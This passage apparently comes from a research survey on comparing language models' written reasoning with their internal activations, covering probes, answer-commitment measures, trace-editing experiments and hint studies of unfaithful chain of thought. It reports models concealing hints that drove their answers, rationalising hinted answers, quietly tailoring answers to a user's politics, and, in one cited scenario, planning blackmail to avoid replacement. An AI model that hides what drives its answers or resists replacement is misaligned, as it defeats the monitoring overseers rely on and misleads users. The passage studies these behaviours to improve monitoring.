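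A monitor that runs during generation can't compute a step's phase, because the phase depends on the trace's final length. It has to estimate that length or use a position that depends only on the past, such as the number of tokens so far. Truncated traces are also a problem, because the formula puts their last step in the final phase even if the model stopped halfway through a calculation.

Steps at the same phase can also serve different functions. In the table above, phase 1 pairs a statement of the task with a calculation. Phase 5 pairs a restatement of the answer with the step that first finds it, which matters to anyone studying when the answer appears. A researcher can label the steps by function, as described earlier, and check how often the labels agree within each phase. If they rarely agree, it may be better to compare steps with the same function, such as calculation or checking,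 wherever they occur.

### Fixed blocks and drift

Another approach avoids matching individual steps and measures the whole path of the activations. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, divided traces into blocks of 500 tokens and averaged the activations in each. They had also tried splitting at line breaks, but the length of the pieces varied too much between models. If h₁ to h_N are the block averages in one layer, u = h_N − h₁ is the overall drift and v_n = h_n − h_(n−1) is the change from one block to the next. They computed three measures and averaged them over layers:

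- Net Change: |u| / N
- Cumulative Change: Σ |v_n|
- Aligned Change: the average cosine between v_n and u

For example, the three block averages (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4) have a drift of (3, 4), whose length is 5. Net Change is 5/3, Cumulative Change is 3 + 4 = 7, and Aligned Change is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7.

Vilas and colleagues tested three 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on science questions, competition mathematics and route planning, with five traces per problem. Traces that reached right answers had larger Net Change and Aligned Change and smaller Cumulative Change. The mean AUCs were 0.71 for Net Change, 0.74 for Cumulative Change and 0.73 for Aligned Change. Vilas and colleagues conclude that successful reasoning moves more directly towards its final state.

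The AUCs pool different problems, however, and all three measures depend on length. If every change between blocks had the same size, s, and the directions were unrelated, a trace of 10 blocks would have a Net Change of 0.30s, a Cumulative Change of 9s and an Aligned Change of 0.33. A trace of 50 blocks would have 0.14s, 49s and 0.14. The shorter trace looks more successful on every measure, although neither moves in a consistent direction. Harder problems tend to have longer traces, so difficulty could produce the reported pattern without any difference in how directly the model reasons.

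An experiment by Vilas and colleagues controls for both prompt and length by stopping all five attempts at a problem after 2,000 tokens. A classifier then used Net and Cumulative Change to choose one to finish. The chosen trace was more accurate than a majority vote of five complete ones in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, and used about 60% fewer tokens. Some of the gains are small, such as those of 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points on the 30-problem mathematics set, which are one and two more problems solved.

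Blocks of this size need long traces. The team problem's solution would fit in a single block, which has no drift to measure.

### States that last for several sentences

A model may spend two sentences checking one solution and ten checking another. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, allow for this by assigning each sentence to one of a few hidden states that can last for any number of sentences. They took the activation at the end of each sentence and compressed it to a short vector z_t. They then assumed that the next vector depends on the current state s:

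z_(t+1) = A_s z_t + b_s + noise,

where each state has its own matrix A_s and vector b_s. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of staying in a state or moving to another. An algorithm estimates the equations and the states together, with no labels for what the states mean.

They compared base models with reasoning models on GSM8K problems that both had solved. With five states in each model, the average run in one state rose from 2.9 sentences in the base model to 8.7 in the reasoning model for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 2.2 to 4.7 for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. When the number of states could differ, the chance of staying in a state hardly changed at either size. The comparison with five states each is fairer, because dividing one state into two creates extra switches.

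Long runs could also arise if each trace stayed near its own question's activations. To test for this, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each trace and refitted the equations. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average run fell from 8.0 to 3.0 sentences, so sentence order matters. But five equally common states in random order would have an average run of only 1.25 sentences. Some of the remaining persistence may therefore reflect differences between questions, or a few very common states.

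Some states correspond to recognisable functions. Harrasse and colleagues had a language model label each sentence by function. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of the self-checks fell in the same state, while sentences that set up a problem or made a plan were spread over several states. A state like this could be used to match the "Wait" step in the team trace with corrections elsewhere, whatever their position.

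It is less certain that the states are the same from one set of questions to another. For three of the four datasets, the transition tables had a similarity of at least 0.85 out of 1. This is limited evidence, because if every state in two four-state models has an 80% chance of repeating at the next step, their similarity is at least 0.80 even if the models switch between completely different states. The average activations of the matched states are better evidence, with cosine similarities of at least 0.76.

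### When pooling questions is legitimate

Whether to pool scores across questions depends on their use. A service that sends hard questions to a larger model has to identify which questions are hard, and the probe can do this even if it ignores the reasoning. The same is true of deciding when not to answer. When Kirin withheld the 30% of answers that a probe scored lowest, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 percentage points. A monitor that handles requests from many users will also make its errors across questions, so a pooled test on realistic traffic is the right measure of its performance.

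Pooling is also reasonable when the label varies within every question. Nearly every trace in Sun and colleagues' data has a step 2 and a step 3, so identifying the question would not help a probe tell the two steps apart. This argument is weaker for step 5, which appears only in longer solutions.

To support a claim that activations reveal how an attempt is going, a researcher with only one trace per question can test whether activations improve on a baseline that uses facts about the question, such as its length, topic and difficulty rating. In Bulut's test of this kind, adding measurements from the first 512 tokens raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.85, and the interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17. In Kirin's second set of puzzles, adding activations raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.73, and the interval for that gain also just included zero. Neither result rules out a modest effect.

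With several traces per question, a direct within-question test is possible, but it can use only questions with both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that n traces include both is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.9, this is 34% with 4 traces and 97% with 32. For p = 0.99, it is 28% even with 32. The test therefore leaves out most questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, and its result may not apply to them.

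## When the answer forms inside the model and when the text states it

Researchers can compare a written trace with an activation log by using each separately to predict, at every step, which final answer the model will give. Answer commitment is the step from which the prediction matches that final answer and no longer changes. If this happens at step 2 for the activations and at step 5 for the text, the model may have had its answer three steps before a reader could tell.

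### Three predictions of the same answer

Boppana and colleagues made three such predictions for the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss (120 billion). They cut each trace after some step and tried to predict which of the question's four lettered options the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct.

They trained an attention probe on activations from traces cut at random points, so that it would work at any length. For the text, they used the Gemini monitor described earlier, which reads the steps so far. They also used forced answering, in which they ended the reasoning early and began the answer for the model, leaving only the letter to fill in. The prediction is the letter the model gives the highest probability.

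Linear probes on a single token failed at this task. The best one was right 31.9% of the time, averaged over all positions in R1's traces on general-knowledge questions. The best attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, and an attention probe trained on random labels was right 28.2% of the time. The answer therefore doesn't seem to be present in a consistent form at every token.

This affects what a probe's steady confidence means. An attention probe has access to every earlier token, so if a token near the end of the question carries the answer, the probe can still find it there 40 steps later. Its confidence could stay high even if the latest activations contained nothing about the answer. (The model's own attention can also go back to that token, so the answer would still be available to the model.)

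### Easy and hard questions

The general-knowledge questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall. On these questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

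Boppana and colleagues summarised the difference by comparing how fast the accuracies rose. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, measured the slopes every 5% of the trace, and averaged the absolute differences between them.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
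| gpt-oss, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the probe's accuracy stays at 90% while the monitor's climbs steadily from 50% to 90% over a trace whose length is set to 1, the score is 0.4. If the probe is always 30 points ahead, the score is 0. R1's score of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the two accuracies rose at about the same rate, although the probe stayed somewhat ahead. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for gpt-oss.

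Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

Part of the gap on easy questions comes from the monitor's instructions not to guess early or solve the question itself. A strong model allowed to solve the question could often predict R1's answer without reading the trace, since both models would get most easy questions right. The gap therefore shows that the text had not yet revealed a conclusion, but not that the activations contained anything an outsider couldn't have guessed. Forced answering is better evidence that R1 could already answer, because R1 itself supplies the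 letter.

The results for smaller models fit this account. In DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained on R1's outputs, the best probe's average accuracy rose from 55.4% with 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% with 32 billion. A larger model can presumably answer more of these questions without reasoning. However, the exact differences between sizes are unreliable. Most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed to find the answer, possibly because their training was unstable.

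### Backtracking and stopping early

If a model writes "Wait" when it is already sure of its answer, a reader will overestimate its doubt. To measure how often this happens, Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These traces averaged 2.0 changes of course, such as backtracking or reconsideration, per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. The paper's abstract says that such changes occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief, but the confident traces still had nearly half the rate of the others.

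The timing of individual changes is harder to interpret. In R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in other stretches. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and it varied with the length of the window and the size of the shift. Frequent backtracking is therefore some evidence that a model was unsure during a trace, but a reader can infer little from a single "Wait" about whether the model's answer changed at that step.

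The probe's confidence was well calibrated, so predictions made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. This allows the model to be stopped early and the probe's answer returned instead. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively.) The method suits multiple-choice tests, since a probe with four outputs can't return a number or a proof.

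Stopping early also prevents some corrections. On a question about Python, the probe reached about 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 focused on the question being about Python 3, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction both changed. A system that stopped at 90% would have returned the incorrect Python 2 answer.

### Counting the steps that agree

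Li, Yang and colleagues compared the two records step by step in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic, planning, knowledge and science. They used the logit lens to get the probability of the correct answer's token at the end of each step, and counted the model as committed if this probability exceeded 0.3. For the text, they used the string match described earlier, which is positive from the step where the correct answer first appears.

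Their main measure is the share of steps at which these two labels match. They also measure the lead, which is the number of steps by which the activations reach the answer before the text does. Here is a made-up trace in which the model writes the answer at step 5:

| Step | Probability of the answer | Above 0.3? | Answer in the text? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | No | No | Yes |
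| 2 | 0.60 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 0.80 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 0.90 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The labels match at two of five steps, so agreement is 0.4. The lead is 5 − 2 = 3 steps. If the model then wrote five more steps of checking, both labels would stay positive and agreement would rise to 0.7, but the lead would stay at 3. If neither record of a trace ever reached the correct answer, agreement would be perfect. The lead is easier to interpret, and a study that reports agreement should also report the lengths of its traces.

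Agreement averaged 61.9% across all models and benchmarks. It was lowest on ProsQA, a test of planning a route through a graph, where it ranged from 4% to 37%. The results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, look suspicious. Agreement there was around 90% for four of the nine models and between 13% and 25% for the other five. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, it was 90% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 19% for the 14-billion one and 90% for the 32-billion one. A fault in how the program tokenised or matched the answers seems more likely than a drastic change in how the models reason that reverses at the largest size.

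MMLU-Pro also affects the comparison of ordinary and reasoning models. At 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's reasoning model had an average agreement 10.6 percentage points lower than the Qwen model it was made from, but the difference shrinks to 1.2 points without MMLU-Pro. Another of the paper's findings, that written reasoning helps most where agreement is lowest, disappears when ProsQA is left out.

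### What string matching and the lens miss

String matching can date the text's conclusion too early because it counts an answer that the model only lists as an option. On MMLU-Pro, the text tended to reach the answer before the activations did. Li, Yang and colleagues say that this is consistent with models retrieving the answer before they write the supporting reasoning, but a list of options would produce the same result. String matching can also date the conclusion too late. In the team problem, a reader can work out that the total is 21 from "each of the 7 recruits 2, so there are 14 new members", one sentence before the string appears.

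The lens also misses answers. At the end of a step, the next token usually starts a new sentence, so the answer may not rank highly even if the model has it. Li, Yang and colleagues checked the lens against Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt and lets the model decode it. Patchscopes found the answer at about 24% of steps where the lens didn't, while the lens almost never found an answer that Patchscopes missed. The lens is therefore fairly reliable when it finds an answer, but not when it doesn't find one.

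These errors carry over into the five kinds of mismatch that the researchers counted:

| Mismatch | When it is counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The labels disagree, and the probability changes by less than 0.02 between steps | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability jumps, but the text label stays the same | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The activations and the text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
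| Silent error correction | Several steps disagree, then agree again without a written correction | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The activations commit at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

The categories overlap, and the total of about 168,000 counts some steps more than once. Li, Yang and colleagues interpret confabulated steps as text the model writes after it has settled on an answer, which would mean that 58.0% of mismatches occur after that point.

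However, the rule doesn't require commitment. It also counts a step as confabulated if the text contains the answer while the lens probability stays near 0. This probably happened often, because about 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence. In such a trace, there can be at most one step where the activations show the answer and the text doesn't yet state it, unless the text never gives the correct answer or the two rules used different thresholds. In many of the other confabulated steps, the text therefore probably contained the answer but the lens didn't detect it, so the 58.0% can't be taken as the share of mismatches that follow commitment.

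The researchers examined 1,704 confabulated steps, which they had selected because the probability barely changed during them. The average probability was 0.85, and the committed answer never changed during these steps, but the selection made such a change almost impossible.

### Truncation, replacement and ablation

Li, Yang and colleagues ran three interventions to test whether the later text matters. The truncation test used 2,088 traces in which confabulated steps were the only mismatch detected. They cut each trace at the confabulated step with the highest answer probability and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away.

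This comparison favours the chosen step because that is where the lens gives the correct answer the highest probability, while a random cut may come before the model has an answer. The result confirms that the lens can predict forced answers. To find out whether the rest of the trace is needed, the researchers would have to compare truncated traces with complete ones. Even the chosen step's small advantage over neighbouring steps was absent on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond.

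The replacement test is more informative because it keeps the rest of the trace. In 1,733 traces, the researchers replaced the text of a confabulated step with equally long text from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. It fell by about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step instead. The text at confabulated steps therefore seems to matter less, although replacing any one step lowers accuracy only slightly, perhaps because other steps repeat its content. On PrOntoQA, a set of formal logic problems, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the model did use that text there.

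In the ablation test, the researchers removed the direction of the answer's token from the activations at one layer, using the formula given earlier with the subtracted term multiplied by 1, 3, 5 or 10. They reported the strength with the largest effect on the answer's probability. At a strength of 10, the new activation contains −9 times the original amount along that direction, so the change pushes the model strongly away from the answer word. In the most affected condition, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model on ProsQA, 11 of 20 answers switched between right and wrong, and some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word. On GPQA-Diamond, at most 10% of answers switched. The researchers report no comparison with equally large changes in random directions. The test may show only that a model needs a word's direction to write that word.

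### Whose answer, and which word

A readout of only the correct answer's probability misses what the model believes when the model is wrong. If the model settles on 27 in the team problem, the probability of the correct answer, 21, stays low. The readout then shows no commitment, even if the model has favoured 27 since the second step.

Scoring the readout against the model's own eventual answer solves this problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, did so for yes/no questions about simple sums. At each token, they computed how strongly the model favoured one verdict:

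δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

The model commits at the first token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of 88%) and then keeps the same sign until the answer appears. For example, if the answer is yes and the values of δ are 0.5, 2.4, −0.3, 2.2 and 3.1, the model commits at the fourth token rather than the second, because δ is negative at the third.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens, on average, before it stated its verdict. In eight cases, it committed early to a wrong answer, which a readout of the correct answer would have missed. The prompt required the verdict on the last of five lines, so part of the lead may come from the tokens needed to fill in the format.

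Another possibility is that the readout detects the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model puzzles with several named candidates. They took the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the second was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. The final answer was readable 86% of the time one token before the model wrote its conclusion, but only 18% of the time sixteen tokens before.

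One of Li, Yang and colleagues' own examples fits this explanation. A model derived a lower bound of 16 in one step, where the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. In the next step, the model wrote that the minimum value was 16, and the probability was 1.00. The lens seems to have registered the writing of the answer rather than its derivation.

The problem does not affect every early readout. When Han and colleagues applied an attention probe to the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and it was readable before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. This is evidence that such probes track the model's choice on multiple-choice questions. The two experiments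 used different models, tasks and probes, so it isn't clear why the results differ. The practical remedy is to train a second probe to predict the next candidate answer the model will mention, then compare the two probes at the same positions.

### Whether the later text is idle

An answer can be readable early and still become more certain as the text continues. In the made-up trace above, the model crosses the 0.3 threshold at step 2 with a probability of 0.6. If that probability is calibrated, there is a 40% chance that the final answer will be different. By step 5, that chance has fallen to 5%, but the label is still "committed".

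Commitment is also defined in hindsight. If a model's answer changes at step 30, the definition places commitment at step 30 or later, so no answer can change after commitment. A fair test would use only what an observer could know at the time, by counting how many of the traces in which the readout is 95% confident end with a different answer. Boppana and colleagues' early stopping comes close to such a test. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, keeping 97% of its accuracy means losing 27 correct answers, so some of the later text affects the answer, although most of it doesn't.

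Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, make the stronger claim that the later steps have little to no influence. They forced an answer after every sentence in traces from three open models and placed the commitment boundary at the sentence where confidence rose most. In the made-up trace, that would be step 2, where the probability rises by 0.5. In a 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually appeared suddenly. Depending on the benchmark, the boundary came after 43% to 68% of the tokens in gpt-oss but after only 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model.

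They left out questions that the models answered correctly without reasoning, which removed the cases where R1 had its answer from the start. Before the boundary, models often held one or more other answers with high confidence and then dropped them. Traces where this happened were more than twice as long as traces that went straight to the final answer.

Scalena and colleagues tested both sides of the boundary by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss's solutions to competition problems and then forcing the model to answer.

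| Share of numbers changed | Answers kept, changes before the boundary | Answers kept, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven. When Scalena and colleagues changed numbers after the boundary, the model still had the intact first part, which was enough to produce the answer by itself. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had no clean copy of the calculation. Changing half of the numbers in the later text still altered 28% of the answers, so the model evidently reads that text, even if it would have reached the same answer without it. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text might also adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions.

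Forced answering also has a bias, because it makes the model answer when it would have continued reasoning. In the distilled models, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers were less accurate than probes, perhaps because the models had little experience of being interrupted while reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic, probes could read the carried digits at points throughout the trace, but the answer the model gave when asked directly usually became stably correct only near the end.

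### Editing the text

Before researchers began comparing written reasoning with activations, they edited it to test its effect on the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. Larger models sometimes gave the same answer anyway.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combined such edits with probes, using five ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four yes/no tasks. At the last token before the reasoning began, a linear probe predicted the eventual answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Replacing the whole trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations.

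A misleading trace had much more effect. On questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, the probes predicted the models' answers with AUCs of about 0.99 before any reasoning. Yet when the researchers gave the models a trace with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model switched its answer more than half of the time. The text can therefore still change an answer that a probe can predict almost perfectly before the reasoning starts.

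Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed answers more often than steering in random directions. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about sports, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. This shows that the direction affects both the reasoning and the answer. But they steered at every token after the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the activation before the reasoning had already determined the answer.

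If an inserted mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the text may still have been important, because the model may have corrected the mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and random characters into the traces of nine reasoning models. They used only problems that every model could solve, and let each model continue eight times from the damaged trace. In most conditions, the models nearly always recovered, though less often when the damage came early. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check", and some kinds of damage more than tripled the length of the trace. When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, such phrases became rarer and accuracy fell. The reasoning models were using the text, although a test that only compared final answers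 would have shown little effect.

Forced answers can make an early step look useless, too. In the team problem, suppose the model always needs to write "7 + 14 = 21" before it can answer. Every forced answer before that sentence will be wrong, even if an earlier sentence made the decisive choice to count 14 new members instead of 2. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a measure that avoids this problem. Researchers delete a sentence, let the model write a new one and finish the trace many times, and keep the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning. If p is the distribution of answers with the original sentence and p′ the one with the replacements, the sentence's importance is

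Σ_a p′(a) log (p′(a) / p(a)).

Suppose the model answers 21 in 90% of runs and 9 in the other 10% with the original sentence, and the shares are 60% and 40% without it. The sentence's importance is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. Sentences with plans or expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, scored higher than those with recalled facts or calculations. This fits the finding that backtracking is more common when the model is uncertain.

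The model may also restore a deleted idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Sentences about the model's own survival were the easiest to eliminate and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would correspond to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points in the probability of each. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

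They also inserted sentences from different sources into the trace. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while some that the model itself had produced at that point in the trace reduced it to zero. Earlier experiments with handwritten mistakes may therefore have underestimated how much models rely on their reasoning.

Editing the trace and probing the activations give the most consistent results on questions that a model can answer without reasoning. On these questions, a probe can read the answer from the activations early, and deleting the trace changes little. Both methods also show that the model relies more on the text for harder problems. But the edits show that models can abandon an answer that was readable early, which a probe applied to unedited traces will rarely reveal.

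The same is true of checks. The sentence "To check, 7 × 3 = 21" in the team trace can't correct anything, because the total is already right. A probe will show no change there, and deleting the sentence will probably leave the answer at 21. To test whether checking helps, a researcher could change the previous sentence to "7 + 14 = 22", let the model continue a hundred times, and count how often it returns to 21. Forcing an answer straight after the 22 would show how often the model gets 21 without the check.

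## Influences on the answer that the written reasoning leaves out

A trace can contain every line of a calculation and still omit the reason the model chose it. Suppose someone adds "A professor thinks the answer is 9" to the team problem, and a model that used to answer 21 now writes "3 + 4 = 7, and 2 more makes 9." A reader can find the mistake, but the professor doesn't appear anywhere in the trace. Researchers set up such cases deliberately so that they know one influence on the answer and can check whether it appears in the trace.

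### The hint experiment

The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. The researcher counts only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, since the written reasoning need not mention a hint the model ignored, and then calculates the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

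In 2025, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hint to questions and checked whether models that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. These figures became the usual evidence against trusting written reasoning, but they cover only two models, both now old.

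Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. For each question, Young picked a wrong option at random as the target. Five of the six kinds were written hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and they produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4 then classified 69.7% of the traces as depending on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

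DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 figure. Young points out that the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosting company may have updated the model, so the increase isn't evidence that the model became more open.

The choice of classifier also matters a great deal. Young ran a second classifier on the same traces. It searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

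| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | According to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks second-worst among the hints in one column and best in the other. Probably nearly every trace contains the word "professor", but far fewer clearly rely on the professor's opinion. This makes an acknowledgement rate hard to interpret without the judge's exact instructions.

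### Hints in the reasoning that the answer omits

Many users see only the answer, so it matters whether hints are mentioned there too. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords related to that hint.

| Keywords found in | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
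| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

All of these percentages are shares of the full 10,506 cases. The 55.4% represents 5,820 cases, which are 63% of the 9,222 in which the reasoning mentions the hint. At one point the paper mistakenly describes the 55.4% as a share of that smaller group. The 5,820 cases are also 63% of the 9,270 with a mention anywhere. Someone who read only the answers would find no sign of the hint in 7,056 cases, or 67% of the total.

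Much of the gap comes from short answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never mentioned a hint in its visible answers, but those answers were often a single letter, which gives no reasons at all. Other cases are more troubling, such as a question about diabetes and urinary catheters where DeepSeek-R1's reasoning favoured option B, but its answer defended the hinted option D with a medical explanation that had not appeared in the reasoning. Models also differed widely in the share of cases with keywords only in the reasoning, which was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

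Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also overcount mentions. The keywords include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a model may well use for other reasons, particularly in thousands of tokens of reasoning. The 11.8% figure for cases with no mention anywhere could therefore be too low or too high.

### Whether the hint caused the switch

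A model that samples its output may give a different answer on a second attempt with the same prompt. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, took problems that a Llama or Qwen model had got wrong and added a hint towards the right answer. They kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. When they reran these problems without the hint, the models solved 59% of them, so many of the switches might have happened without it. Hints towards a random wrong option, like Young's, are less vulnerable to this because a second attempt will seldom land on that option by chance.

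Guan and colleagues solve this by running each question many times with and without the hint. If the hint raises the share of runs that end in option B from 30% to 60%, at least half of the B answers given with the hint, (60 − 30)/60, must be due to it, although nobody can tell which ones. They drop questions on which the hint has too little effect. This method is sounder, but it can leave few questions, and different ones for each model, which makes models hard to compare.

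### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint doesn't show that a trace is unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over many layers, so the trace may only be incomplete.

They tested whether a hint can act through a trace that never mentions it. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, and let c and c_h be the traces that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

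direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)],

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)].

The direct effect is the change in p from adding the hint while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect is the change in p from replacing the old trace with the one the model wrote when given the hint, while leaving the hint out of the question. For example, if p is 10% with neither change, 30% with only the hint added and 50% with only the trace replaced, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40.

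When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small chat models on all three sets of questions, so these traces did affect the answer. They could still be rationalisations, because the line "3 + 4 = 7, and 2 more makes 9" will push a model towards 9 whether it came from misreading the question or from a search for steps that lead to the professor's number.

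Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and the professor hint, this chance approached 90% at k = 16. They take the rise with k as a sign that the model tends to leave the hint out for lack of room. But the chance rises with k for any behaviour that happens occasionally. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89% of the time. A monitor with only one trace would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

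A better part of their case is the difference between hints. More samples hardly helped the small models when the hint was an answer in the metadata or a black square beside an option. Models may simply treat a person's opinion as something worth discussing and a formatting mark as something that isn't. (The judge they used to detect mentions had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, so the exact rates are unreliable.)

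### Preferences and passing remarks

Most hints in these experiments state an answer next to the question. In actual use, an assistant is more likely to pick up its user's preferences from emails or files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested cues of this kind with 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives information that reveals the user's politics, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as an email chain. This information appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

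Gema and colleagues looked at answers that took the user's side and counted the reasoning traces that contained a stated decision to tailor the answer. For every model, such statements were less common with raw material than with a summary, and with a tool result than with a message. The gap between message and tool result ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Poor comprehension doesn't explain the pattern well, since each of the 11 models given a separate reading test identified the user's side more than 80% of the time.

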